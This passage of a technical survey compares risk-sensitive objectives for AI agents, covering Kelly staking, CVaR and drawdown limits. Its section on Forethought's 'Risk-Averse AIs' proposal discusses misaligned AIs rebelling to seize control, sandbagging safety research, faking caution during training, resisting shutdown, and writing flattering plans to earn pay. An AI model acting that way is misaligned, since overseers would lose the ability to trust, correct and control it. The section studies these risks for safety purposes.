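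The result also depends on whether agents share their gains. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies on independent coins and divides their combined wealth equally among them after every round. The pool then grows by almost 5% a round even at full stakes, because the developer receives the average result across all the copies. If the copies never share, there is only about a 13% chance that even one of them is ahead after 1,000 rounds. Peters and Adamou accept expected values where such pooling exists. As with the many-copies argument in the previous section, a fault shared by all the copies would undo the benefit.

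### Training agents on the game

Reinforcement learning estimates the mean from a limited number of runs, so it might miss the rare runs that end in a fortune and learn a sensible stake by accident. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues tested this with PPO, a standard training algorithm, in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023). Their agent chose its stake each round, and its reward was the change in its wealth. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. A constant stake of just under 70% would give about the same median, so the agent's policy was less extreme than staking everything, but still ruinous.

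Baumann and colleagues then trained the agent on the change in the logarithm of wealth. The median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883. The rise in the mean is misleading, because 100 runs are too few to catch the rare fortunes. When they ran the first policy, trained on plain wealth, a million times, its mean was about 48,010. That policy therefore had the higher average but did worse in nearly every run.

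The logarithmic agent also fell well short of the best policy. A player who always stakes 25% has a median of about 49,800 after 1,000 rounds. The reported figures are close to what a constant stake of 10% would give, and in some training runs the agent got stuck at a stake of zero. Training can miss the best policy even when the objective is correct.

Designers often won't know how an agent's gains depend on its wealth, so Baumann and colleagues also tried to learn the right scale from data. They recorded one run at full stakes, estimated how the size of the changes varied with current wealth, and built a scale on which the changes had roughly constant variance. An agent trained on this scale reached a median of 17,517. On two standard control problems, they changed the length of a pole or a robot arm between training and testing. The learned scale helped slightly with the pole, and the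 agent controlling the arm succeeded only when trained with it.

Three of these researchers returned to the game with new co-authors in a tutorial, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026). They first explain why average-reward reinforcement learning, a familiar alternative, fails. It maximizes reward per step over an endless run, which resembles growth over time, but it still recommends staking everything because it takes the expectation before it averages over time.

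The tutorial describes two other methods with which agents learned to win. One adds an estimate of the growth rate, taken from a sliding window of recent steps, to the usual objective. The other repeats the same choice many times within an episode and carries wealth over, so that compounding shows up in training. So far researchers have tried all of these methods only on simple problems. In a more complex environment, the right scale may also depend on the agent's state and actions, which none of the methods handles well.

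Another of the tutorial's examples makes a weaker case for a new objective. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed. Expected return over the whole run already accounts for this. The expected total from always taking the direct route can never exceed 8,910 points, and the safe route's expected total is higher from the 23rd trip on. The mistake here is planning one trip at a time. A longer horizon doesn't help in the coin game, because staking everything gives the highest expected wealth however many rounds remain.

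### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics of the Kelly stake but denied that a long horizon makes it right for everyone. A player whose utility is the square root of wealth is averse to risk, though less so than one with logarithmic utility. This player's best stake is exactly 50% each round, however long the game lasts, even though the typical player's growth at that stake is zero. After 1,000 rounds, a Kelly player has about a 96% chance of being ahead of this player. But the 50% stake multiplies expected utility by about 500 over those rounds, compared with about 106 for the Kelly stake, and the ratio between them keeps growing with more rounds. The 50% stake does better on this measure because its gains in the few remaining games are large enough to make up for falling behind in the rest.

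More cautious players also have reason to depart from Kelly. Someone whose utility is −1/wealth should stake about 12.5%, again at every horizon. The Kelly player will almost surely end up richer in the long run, but this person cares more about the unlucky runs in which the larger stake does worse. The probability of being ahead can't settle the choice for people who also care how far ahead or behind they are.

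Defenders of growth reply that no individual ever receives an expected utility. Peters and Adamou write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility." The player who stakes half will almost certainly end up with less wealth, and so less utility, than the Kelly player, and the large gains that justify the stake occur in games that this player will almost certainly never see. They also point to experiments in which, as their theory predicts, people's apparent attitude to risk changed when gains switched from additive to multiplicative.

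This reply doesn't refute Samuelson. The axioms make expected utility a summary of which gambles someone prefers, and they don't require anyone to experience the average. Evidence that people adapt to multiplicative gains supports the theory as a description of behavior, but someone who knowingly prefers a small chance of a fortune is making no error. The Kelly player's advantage can also take many rounds to become reliable. After 10 rounds, the player who stakes half has a 38% chance of being ahead of the Kelly player, and after 100 rounds the chance is still about 31%. An agent that makes a few dozen compounding decisions in a month is still far from the long-run limit.

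The Kelly stake still seems a sensible default for an agent that reinvests its principal's money, if the principal has no firm view about risk. It avoids the worst mistake in the table, staking so much that the money shrinks in a typical run. Samuelson's argument rules out only the claim that logarithmic utility is a mathematical requirement for every principal.

### Caution as a defense against rebellion

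Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses concave utility for a very different purpose. It addresses the risk that a future AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and will try to seize control to achieve them. The paper proposes paying AIs for their work and training them to value each further dollar less, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a modest wage to a risky rebellion.

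The utility function they recommend is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and a sets how cautious it is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent makes the same choice about a given gamble in dollars whatever it already owns. Utility can never exceed 1. With a = 0.01, the authors' main example, $100 gives a utility of 0.63 and $500 gives 0.993, so there is almost nothing left to gain after that.

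Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, which would bring it unlimited wealth, and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Its expected utility is then at most 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects humans to honor a promised payment of x with a probability of only 51%, which is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperation is better when

x > 100 × ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ 393.2,

so a promise of $394 is enough. The prize for rebellion could be a billion dollars or the whole universe without changing the answer. An AI with linear utility would demand more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the promise.

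In general, the payment must exceed (1/a) ln(p/(p − q)), where p is the AI's estimate of the probability that it will be paid if it cooperates, and q is its estimate of the probability that a rebellion would succeed. If p is 90% and q is 50%, a payment of about $81 is enough. The required payment rises without limit as q approaches p, and no payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as its developers are to pay.

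At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is worth about 10 cents a day, or roughly 0.1% of what leading labs charge for an AI's output. The recommended payment is much higher, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs might deserve it. There is also room for error in a. If a is too high, the AI will prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a 51% chance of $394. If a is 10,000 times lower, the AI is almost risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000, and the price of cooperation rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for a very capable AI.

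### Whether a cautious AI would still be useful

Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI could still be a good choice for running a business or doing research, because it is averse to risk only in its own resources and its pay can give it a different attitude toward everyone else's. Hedge funds do this with traders, who are mostly cautious with their own money but get bonuses that encourage them to take risks with the fund's. In principle, an AI that receives a fixed sum with a probability proportional to its principal's profit will maximize expected profit, however cautious it is about its own wealth.

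Another concern is that an AI with $1,000 might not bother to work for an extra dollar. One reply is that a utility function of this kind describes choices between gambles and implies nothing about effort. People work less as they get richer because they dislike effort, and it might be possible to train AIs without that dislike.

If an AI is misaligned, caution could make it more useful. Such an AI has a reason to underperform on safety research, because good research would make a rebellion less likely to succeed. If one task would cut the rebellion's chance of success from 50% to 49%, developers would have to promise an AI with linear utility almost 2% of the universe to make the task worthwhile, while $1.99 would be enough for the AI in the main example.

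One proposed training method keeps expected return as the objective. Developers would pay the AI during ordinary training, setting each payment to raise the AI's utility in proportion to the reward. Any policy that maximizes expected return then also maximizes the expected utility of the AI's wealth. Equal rewards earn growing payments. If each reward is worth 0.1 units of utility, the first three bring $10.54, $11.78 and $13.35. The method cannot teach an AI to value further gains less if a task can only succeed or fail, because every AI that prefers more money will then maximize the chance of success.

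### Why this form of caution

Forethought prefers constant absolute risk aversion to rank-dependent utility, which gives outcomes more weight the worse they rank. CVaR is an extreme case that puts all the weight on the worst fraction α of outcomes. Rank-dependent agents violate the independence axiom, which can expose them to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. A sophisticated AI might notice this problem and abandon its caution. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion wouldn't have this reason to change, because it satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory.

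Logarithmic utility also values each further gain less, but it makes an agent stake more as it gets richer. In the coin game, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion and a risk-aversion coefficient of a = 0.01 would stake about $25 each round, whatever its wealth. At a wealth of $100, this matches the Kelly stake, which maximizes expected logarithmic utility. At $10,000, the Kelly stake is $2,500. Baumann and colleagues tried an exponential utility function of this type in their experiments, and their agents consistently learned to stake nothing. Constant absolute risk aversion is a poor rule for growing wealth, but Forethought wants this reluctance to take larger risks in an AI that might otherwise accumulate resources for a rebellion.

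Constant absolute risk aversion is also immune to the many-copies argument. The utility lost on each bet multiplies across independent bets:

E[e^(−a(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = E[e^(−aX₁)] × … × E[e^(−aXₙ)].

The agent refuses any bet whose factor is greater than 1. Multiplying a hundred such factors gives an even larger product, so an agent that turns down one of the $1,000-or-$750 tosses from the previous section also turns down 100 of them. Samuelson made the general point in 1963. The same property makes training easier, because developers can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has or expects to receive.

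For an agent that looks after someone else's money, these are mostly drawbacks. Suppose an agent of this type is indifferent between accepting and refusing a bet with equal chances of winning $110 and losing $100, which is only mild caution. It must then refuse any bet with an even chance of losing more than about $760, however large the possible gain. Forethought concedes that constant absolute risk aversion describes human preferences badly, but still recommends it as a training target.

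### Objections to the proposal

Critics responding to the proposal online objected that a cautious AI might wait until it was almost certain to win, while a bolder one might rebel early, fail and give the world an unmistakable warning. The authors replied that an AI would rebel early only if it had a real chance of success, so the warning would come at a serious risk. They would rather pay a cautious AI to reveal its goals. For example, a developer could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to charity, and see whether it spent the money on something else. One critic doubted that this would persuade governments as much as a failed takeover would, and that seems right. But the cautious AI could do useful safety work in the meantime, and the same critic thought that, on balance, risk aversion would probably be good if developers could achieve it.

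The main uncertainty is whether developers can make an AI cautious in this way. They can train it on small gambles but not on real opportunities to seize control, and a misaligned AI might fake caution during training. The paper argues that caution is simpler to teach than a full set of human values and that even rough caution would help. A later section describes an experiment on whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to high ones.

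A deeper objection is that caution may itself motivate rebellion. The recommended utility function is bounded above but not below. For an AI with a = 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of an outcome as bad as losing $2,000 outweighs an almost certain gain of any size. Such an AI might want control so that nobody could ever seriously harm it.

Forethought answers that the AI would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. An extra $394 makes that $2,000 disaster about 50 times less bad. The AI should therefore still cooperate if it is more likely to have received its pay when a disaster strikes than to prevent the disaster by rebelling. This argument only covers disasters that money can soften. If the AI fears being shut down for good or losing everything to a rival, pay helps little, and even a modest chance of preventing the disaster may justify rebellion. Forethought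 also concedes that an AI that valued only human welfare might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of catastrophe, so it advises against combining the proposed utility function with that goal.

Outsiders might also try to bribe or threaten a cautious AI. Larger bribes achieve little, since the AI places almost no value on money beyond a few hundred dollars and will favor whoever seems more likely to pay. Threats are more worrying because there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be. Proponents expect developers to win such contests, because developers can observe the AI more closely and any threat might be a test, and suggest rewarding AIs that report threats. These answers depend on how well developers monitor their systems.

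Critics also pointed out that payment buys only work that someone can check. If an AI gets paid when humans adopt its safety plan, it will write a plan that pleases them. The proposed remedy is to pay a basic wage for following instructions, whether or not anyone adopts the plan, and add a bonus years later if the work proves good. This removes the incentive to flatter, but it works only if the AI believes that its developers will survive, be able to judge the work and keep their promise.

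### Whose losses the utility function covers

A trading agent with the Kelly player's logarithmic utility, applied to its principal's account, protects the principal from stakes that are too large. Forethought's AI also has concave utility, but only over what the AI itself owns. This is meant to discourage the AI from gambling for power, and it doesn't directly protect the principal from ordinary losses.

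Suppose an AI with a = 0.01 manages an account and receives $400 whenever a run gains at least 10. Policy A earns this bonus 95% of the time and policy B never does, so the AI chooses A. It would do so whether the remaining 5% of runs lost the principal 90 or 9,000. A better payment rule could fix this, but the developer would first have to decide how much the principal minds each loss, as any designer of a reward must.

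## The case for optimizing the worst fraction of outcomes

A designer can optimize CVaR without assigning a utility to every possible loss. The designer only needs to measure outcomes in a common unit and choose the tail level α, a single number that sets how cautious the agent is.

Much of the case for CVaR grew out of dissatisfaction with VaR, which banking rules have long used. VaR doesn't measure the size of the losses beyond it, and it can rate one large bet as less risky than several small independent ones.

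### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. For any two ventures with uncertain gains and losses:

- Monotonicity: if one venture does at least as well as the other in every circumstance, it is no riskier.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain gain of 10 lowers the risk by 10.
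- Positive homogeneity: doubling every gain and loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of the two ventures together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Subtracting the standard deviation of returns from their mean is a natural way to discourage risk, but Sarykalin and colleagues point out that such combinations violate monotonicity. A free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, so an agent with this objective would throw the ticket away.

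VaR violates subadditivity. Policy A from the first section, which gains 10 in 95% of runs and loses 90 in the rest, shows this. The table gives the total from several independent runs of A, at a tail level of 10%.

| Runs of A | 10th percentile of the total | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −40 |
| 2 | 20 | −80 |
| 3 | −70 | −77 |

The chance of at least one loss is 9.75% with two runs, just too small to affect the 10th percentile, and 14.3% with three. VaR is the 10th percentile with the sign reversed, so it is −10 for one run, −20 for two and 70 for three. CVaR, whose sign is not reversed here, is −77 for three runs, much better than three times the single-run value of −40.

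An agent that optimized VaR would therefore avoid spreading its risks. Suppose it can make either three independent runs of A or one run at triple stakes, which gains 30 or loses 270. Both gain 15 on average. The 10th percentile is 30 for the single large run and −70 for the three small ones, so an agent optimizing VaR would choose the large run. An agent optimizing CVaR would choose the three small runs, which have a CVaR of −77, compared with −120 for the large run.

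Coherence is a good argument against VaR, but not against expected return or the worst possible outcome, which are also coherent. Coherence also requires positive homogeneity, which is questionable for an agent with a limited budget. If the budget is 50, the agent can continue after a loss of 40 but not after a loss of 80, so doubling the loss does more than double the harm.

Prashanth and Fu note that coherent measures are also convex, which makes them easier to optimize than VaR. The advantage is large for portfolios, where *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) uses linear programming to solve problems that would otherwise be too big. Much of this advantage disappears when the policy is a neural network, because the return is then a complicated function of the parameters.

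### Finding the tail with a target

To optimize CVaR directly, one would need to know which runs make up the worst fraction, and that changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoid the problem by calculating VaR and optimizing CVaR at the same time. Their formula is the one with a target b from the first section:

CVaR(α) = max over b of {b − (1/α) E[max(b − Z, 0)]}.

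For policy A at a tail level of 10%, the expression in braces is

0.5b − 45 for b between −90 and 10, and 50 − 9b for b above 10.

The objective rises from −90 at b = −90 to −40 at b = 10 and then falls steeply, so its maximum, the CVaR, is −40, as before. Raising the target b by 1 adds 1 to the first term but increases the penalty by ten times the probability of falling short. Between −90 and 10, that probability is 5%, so the objective rises by 0.5. Above 10, every run falls short, so the objective drops by 9. The best target is always a return that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest, so the method also gives VaR.

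For a fixed target b, the best policy has the highest average of min(Z, b), where Z is the return. The function min(Z, b) is a concave utility because each unit of return counts fully up to b and not at all beyond it.

### Learning from the worst runs

The most direct way to train for CVaR is a policy gradient that Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* describes the steps:

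1. Run the current policy N times and record each return Rᵢ.
2. Find the cutoff q, the return a fraction α of the way up from the worst run.
3. Drop every run above the cutoff, and give each remaining run the weight Rᵢ − q, which is zero or negative.
4. Adjust the parameters to make the actions in the remaining runs less likely, in proportion to the size of the weights.

In symbols, the parameters move in the direction

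(1/(αN)) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(run i),

where the sum covers runs with Rᵢ ≤ q, π(run i) is the probability that the policy gives to the actions in run i, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest.

Suppose an agent is still undecided between A and B, which always gains 3. It makes 100 runs, 40 with A and 60 with B, and two of the A runs lose 90 each. At a tail level of 10%, the worst ten runs are these two and eight runs of B, so the cutoff is 3. The two losses each get a weight of −93, and the eight runs of B get zero. The update makes A less likely, and the 38 successful runs of A have no influence. Over many batches the agent settles on B, which is the correct choice at this tail level. However, about 13% of batches with 40 runs of A contain no loss, and the agent learns nothing from them. A later section covers how much data this method wastes.

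Designers usually apply the method to policies that depend only on the current state, but the best policy for CVaR may also depend on past rewards, as the first section showed.

### Tracking progress towards a target

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, show how to find the best policy of all, including those with memory. They work with costs, but the construction is the same for rewards. It starts by fixing a target b, so that the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall below b at the end of the run. The agent keeps track of how much of the target is still outstanding:

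b₀ = b and bₜ = bₜ₋₁ − rₜ.

The original rewards now only update this record. The agent receives a single new reward after the last step, equal to −max(bₙ, 0), the negative of the final shortfall. Because the agent needs to know only the current state and the outstanding target, standard methods can work backwards from the last step to find the best action for each combination of the two. The designer then repeats this for other values of b, puts the resulting shortfalls into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and keeps the target that gives the highest CVaR.

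Their example is a gambler who starts with 5 and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. Before each game the gambler can stake any whole number up to the current capital. Staking everything each time maximizes expected capital, and ends with 160 in 33% of runs and nothing in the others. Bäuerle and Ott computed the best policy for twelve tail levels and simulated each one 100,000 times. Here are four of them, with the average final capital over different fractions of the worst runs:

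| Policy optimized for | Worst 88% | Worst 51% | Worst 12% | Worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 88% | 36.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 51% | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 12% | 6.82 | 6.68 | 5.70 | 2.16 |
| α = 2.5% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each policy does best at its own tail level. The policy for 88% still stakes everything, while the one for 2.5% never bets, and only α differs between them. The policy for 51% may be less cautious than it sounds, because it leaves the gambler with nothing in at least one run in seven. A policy can often ruin the gambler and still score well on CVaR at a moderate tail level if the other bad runs turn out well enough.

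Bäuerle and Ott acknowledge that the computation is hard. Each candidate target requires solving a complete decision problem, and CVaR as a function of the target can have several peaks, so a simple uphill search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

### A reward at every step

Learning from a single payoff at the end is also difficult, especially after a month of work, because the agent cannot easily tell which of its actions helped. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give the agent a reward at each step for reducing the shortfall:

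max(bₜ₋₁, 0) − max(bₜ, 0).

Suppose the target is 10 and the original rewards are 4, 8 and −5. The outstanding target goes from 10 to 6, then to −2 (a surplus of 2), and then to 3. The new rewards are 4, 6 and −3. The gain of 8 counts as only 6 because it overshoots the target by 2, and the loss of 5 counts as only 3 because the surplus offsets the rest. The new rewards add up to 7, the drop in the shortfall from 10 to 3. This total differs from Bäuerle and Ott's final payoff only by the initial target, so the best policy is the same.

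For runs of fixed length, the idea is an instance of the general method of Nägele and colleagues from the first section, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* describes an earlier technique, return capping, with equivalent rewards. The main advance is for runs that never end, in which a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. In these runs, Bäuerle and Ott's final payoff never arrives. Most algorithms estimate the value of each state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state. Muni and colleagues prove that, without rewards along the way, the only bounded and consistent estimates are zero for every state. An algorithm that keeps its estimates within bounds would therefore assign every policy the same value. With the new rewards, the only bounded solution is the correct one.

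In a test of the method, a simulated robot lost 1 point per move and 10 for entering a crater, and its moves sometimes went astray. The robot learned the best action for about 5,000 values of the outstanding target at once, so one training run produced policies for every tail level. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and at an α of roughly 50–60% it switched to a longer, safer route.

The robot's world was small enough to store its values in a table, and Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. Their method also rounds the outstanding target to a grid with spacing Δ. The resulting error in CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), a bound that grows as the agent looks further ahead or focuses on a smaller tail. A cautious agent with a long horizon therefore needs a very fine grid to guarantee a good policy.

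### Agents with no end of run

CVaR of the total return can only be computed if runs end and have a total, so it doesn't apply to an agent that monitors servers indefinitely. Discounting gives a finite total but makes late disasters almost irrelevant. At a discount of 1% per step, a loss at step 1,000 counts for less than 1/20,000 of its size.

Another option is to divide the total by the number of steps, but over a long run this removes the tail, just as averaging over many independent copies does. An agent that repeats policy A forever gains about 5 per task in almost every run, so it prefers A to B whatever fraction of worst outcomes it optimizes.

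*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead applies CVaR to the cost of a single step once the agent has settled into a steady pattern. If each task counts as one step, policy A has a long-run CVaR of −40 at a tail level of 10%, because 5% of its tasks lose 90. Policy B's is 3, so the agent chooses B.

Their algorithm learns from one continuous run and updates three things after every step:

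- The cutoff for the worst costs. At a tail level of 10%, it moves up by nine small units if the latest cost exceeded it and down by one unit otherwise, so it settles where one cost in ten is higher.
- The estimated long-run cost of the latest action. This uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which replaces a cost C with v + max(C − v, 0)/α, where v is the current cutoff.
- The policy, which shifts slightly towards the actions with the lowest estimated costs.

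The policy has to change more slowly than the cutoff, because each policy change alters the distribution of costs and therefore the correct cutoff. Wang, Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates keep up with the policy, and that the policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to one late enough in training. One of their conditions is very restrictive, because it requires a state in which the agent spends more than half its time, whatever policy it follows.

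The algorithm also worked on a problem that violates this condition, deciding when to replace a worn machine. For each of two cost distributions, it finished with the best of the 32 possible policies in all 30 trials, while a competing method did so in 28 trials for one distribution and 29 for the other. But the initial settings already favored the best policy, and both methods always found it in a further comparison from other starting points. In an energy-storage problem, the policy with the best CVaR also had the lowest average cost, so an agent trained on average cost could have done as well. These experiments show that the algorithm can find good policies in small problems, but they are weak evidence that optimizing long-run CVaR improves an agent's behavior.

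Long-run CVaR also ignores the order of losses, as Wang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Ten bad steps in a row count the same as ten spread over a month, even though the consecutive losses might exhaust a budget that could cover the scattered ones.

### Protection against wrong probabilities

There is another argument for CVaR that may appeal even to someone who cares only about expected return. Every coherent measure is equivalent to a worst-case average over some set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the original one does:

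CVaR(α) = min E_Q[Z], over all distributions Q with Q(z) ≤ P(z)/α for every outcome z.

This is why CVaR at 10% treats policy A's 5% chance of a loss as if it were 50%. Supporters see this as protection against model error, because an agent may learn in a simulator that understates how often things go wrong. If no outcome is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the agent's true expected return is at least its simulated CVaR at 10%.

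This also gives the designer a way to choose α. Policy A has a higher average than B only if its true chance of a loss is below 7%, which is 1.4 times the assumed 5%, so A has the higher CVaR only when α exceeds about 71%, or 1/1.4. A designer who suspects that losses could be twice as common as in the simulator would set α to 50% and get an agent that chooses B.

A defender of expected return would reply that the designer should put probabilities on the possible errors instead of assuming the worst. If there is an 80% chance that the true loss rate is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 10%, the overall rate is 6%, and A still averages 4. Planning for the worst case gives up this advantage. The reply is convincing when the designer has some basis for these probabilities, but there may be none for a new kind of agent.

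The protection covers only errors in the probabilities of outcomes that the simulator contains. If the loss from policy A is 9,000 rather than 90, the true average is about −440, far below the supposed floor of −40. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest mixing CVaR at several tail levels when the tail is poorly modeled, so that the result depends less on the most extreme losses.

For an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, the worst case becomes a game against an imaginary opponent who changes the probabilities during the run. In *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, Feinberg and Ding (2022) study a version that includes the tail level in the agent's state, but its standard solution method gives only a lower bound on CVaR. Such step-by-step versions can fail, for reasons a later section explains.

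Long runs also weaken the guarantee, because the limit of 1/α applies to the whole run and errors at individual steps multiply. If each step towards some disaster is 10% more likely in reality than in the simulator, a sequence of 25 steps is almost eleven times as likely, which exceeds the factor of ten that CVaR at 10% covers.

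## The case for limiting drawdown

CVaR of the total return depends on how all of a policy's possible runs end, so a supervisor who checks a month-long run after two weeks cannot tell from that run alone whether the agent is keeping to a CVaR limit. Drawdown is easier to monitor because it requires only the current value and the highest value so far. The supervisor can stop the agent as soon as it breaches a drawdown limit.

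Investors watch drawdown because it can force a sale before prices recover and affects whether a fund survives. Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2017) note in *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments* that a large drawdown can lead investors to withdraw their money, and that the US futures regulator requires advisers to disclose their worst drawdown. Malekpour and Barmish write in *A Drawdown Formula for Stock Trading Via Linear Feedback* that investors often avoid funds with a history of large drawdowns. An operator might likewise replace an agent after a large drawdown, even if the agent would have recovered.

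Designers can account for dismissal and still maximize expected return by simulating dismissal in training. If every training run ends when the drawdown reaches 20%, the agent will learn to avoid drawdowns that large whenever doing so raises its expected return. However, designers must predict when operators will lose patience, and this method doesn't give the supervisor a limit to check while the deployed agent is running.

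Drawdown is less useful for judging whether an agent is any good. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, proposes using it to decide when to stop a trading strategy. The method takes the strategy's Sharpe ratio, roughly its average yearly gain divided by the standard deviation of that gain, and simulates how far a sound strategy falls by chance. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, one run in ten has a maximum drawdown above 0.97 standard deviations within a year, so a deeper fall is a reason to doubt the strategy. But if the true ratio is only 0.5, the median maximum drawdown is 0.90 standard deviations, so more than half of these much worse strategies would pass.

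### Staking only the surplus

The classic result on drawdown limits comes from Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*. Their investor never wants wealth V to fall below a fraction k of its past peak M, and without this floor would put the same fraction of wealth at risk at every level of wealth. The best amount to put at risk is then proportional to the surplus over the floor:

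exposure = m × (V − kM),

where the multiplier m depends on the market and on the investor's attitude to risk. With a floor of 80% and a multiplier of 2, exposure changes as follows:

| Wealth | Peak | Floor | Surplus | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 96 | 24 | 48 |

An investor who kept 40% of wealth at risk would still have 36 at risk when wealth fell to 90, and 32 when it fell to 80. Under Grossman and Zhou's rule, a 10% fall in the risky asset always cuts the surplus by 20%, so repeated falls shrink it from 20 to 16 to 12.8 and so on without using it up.

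This investor adds little exposure after a gain at a new high. From a peak of 100, a gain of 5 also raises the floor by 4, so the surplus grows only to 21 and exposure rises from 40 to 42. A loss of 5 leaves the floor unchanged and cuts exposure to 30. Exposure therefore falls on average unless gains are at least five times as likely as losses. Grossman and Zhou show that an investor at a new high should generally expect to reduce exposure, while one close to the floor should expect to increase it.

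### Stuck at the floor

An agent that reaches the floor can no longer take any risk, so it may never recover. Hsieh proves that an action is safe if and only if its worst possible loss, including costs, is no larger than the surplus. With no surplus left, doing nothing is the only safe action if every other action might lose something.

An agent can also get stuck above the floor if its options come in fixed sizes. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000, has a floor of 80%, and repeats policy A from the first section, which usually gains 10 but sometimes loses 90. If the first two tasks each lose 90, it has 820 left and a surplus of 20, so it cannot risk A again. It stays at 820 unless it can use policy B, which earns 3 per task without risk and would give it enough surplus to return to A after 24 tasks.

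The operator could rescue a stuck agent by resetting its peak to its current value, but each reset allows another loss of 20%. If an agent starts at 100 and is reset each time it hits the floor, its value can fall to 80, then 64, then 51.2.

Getting stuck at the drawdown floor matters more when more of the run remains. Kardaras and colleagues consider an investor who ignores the floor and maximizes growth until wealth hits it, after which all the money has to stay in a safe asset. By their criterion, this is the best strategy for a run that ends at that moment, but a bad one for a longer run. Similarly, an agent that maximizes expected final wealth should risk its whole surplus above the floor on the last step if the odds are favorable, because it won't need the surplus afterward. Designers who combine a drawdown limit with a deadline should therefore expect the agent to take more risk near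 the end.

### The growth that a floor gives up

Kardaras and colleagues prove that if prices move continuously, the best possible long-run growth rate under a floor k is (1 − k) times the best rate without one. A floor of 80% therefore lowers the best growth rate by four fifths. They measure growth relative to a baseline such as a savings account.

The strategy that achieves this rate puts the surplus in the Kelly portfolio, which maximizes growth when there is no floor. Whenever the Kelly portfolio reaches a new high, the investor with a floor has multiplied the initial wealth by that portfolio's growth factor raised to the power 1 − k. When the Kelly portfolio first reaches 1,000 times its starting value, an investor with a floor of 50% has about 32 times the initial wealth, and one with a floor of 80% has about four times.

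An investor who never lets wealth fall below 80% of its peak has 20% of it in the Kelly portfolio when wealth is at a peak. In the standard model of steadily fluctuating prices, this investor gets 20% of the Kelly growth rate, while someone who kept exactly 20% in the Kelly portfolio at all times would get 36%. The first investor gives up the extra growth to guarantee the 80% limit, since keeping a constant 20% in the Kelly portfolio will eventually take wealth below any given fraction of its peak. The Kelly portfolio repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to losing everything it had at its peak.

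Whether the guarantee is worth this much depends on why the past peak should matter. An agent with a drawdown limit is more cautious after the peaked path from the first section than after the steady one, even if its wealth and opportunities are the same. This extra caution makes sense if the principal will withdraw money after a large fall from the peak, but it is harder to justify if nobody reacts to the peak.

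A floor can also be an indirect way to make an agent more risk-averse. Kardaras and colleagues describe a theorem by Cherny and Obłój on investors with power utility functions, such as the square root. On the usual scale of risk aversion, the square root scores 0.5 and the logarithm scores 1. For the long-run growth of expected utility, imposing an 80% floor on the square-root investor is equivalent to raising their risk aversion to 0.9. Designers who only want more caution could therefore use a more concave utility and ignore the peak. But maximizing expected utility does not, in general, guarantee that every run stays above a floor.

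Grossman and Zhou's result assumes that the investor can adjust continuously, but an agent that acts in separate steps can't reduce its exposure partway through one. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (Klass and Nowicki, 2005) shows that the strategy no longer gives the best long-run growth in this case. It may also breach the drawdown limit. With a multiplier of 2, the surplus can absorb a 50% fall in the risky asset within one step, but with a multiplier of 4, only 25%.

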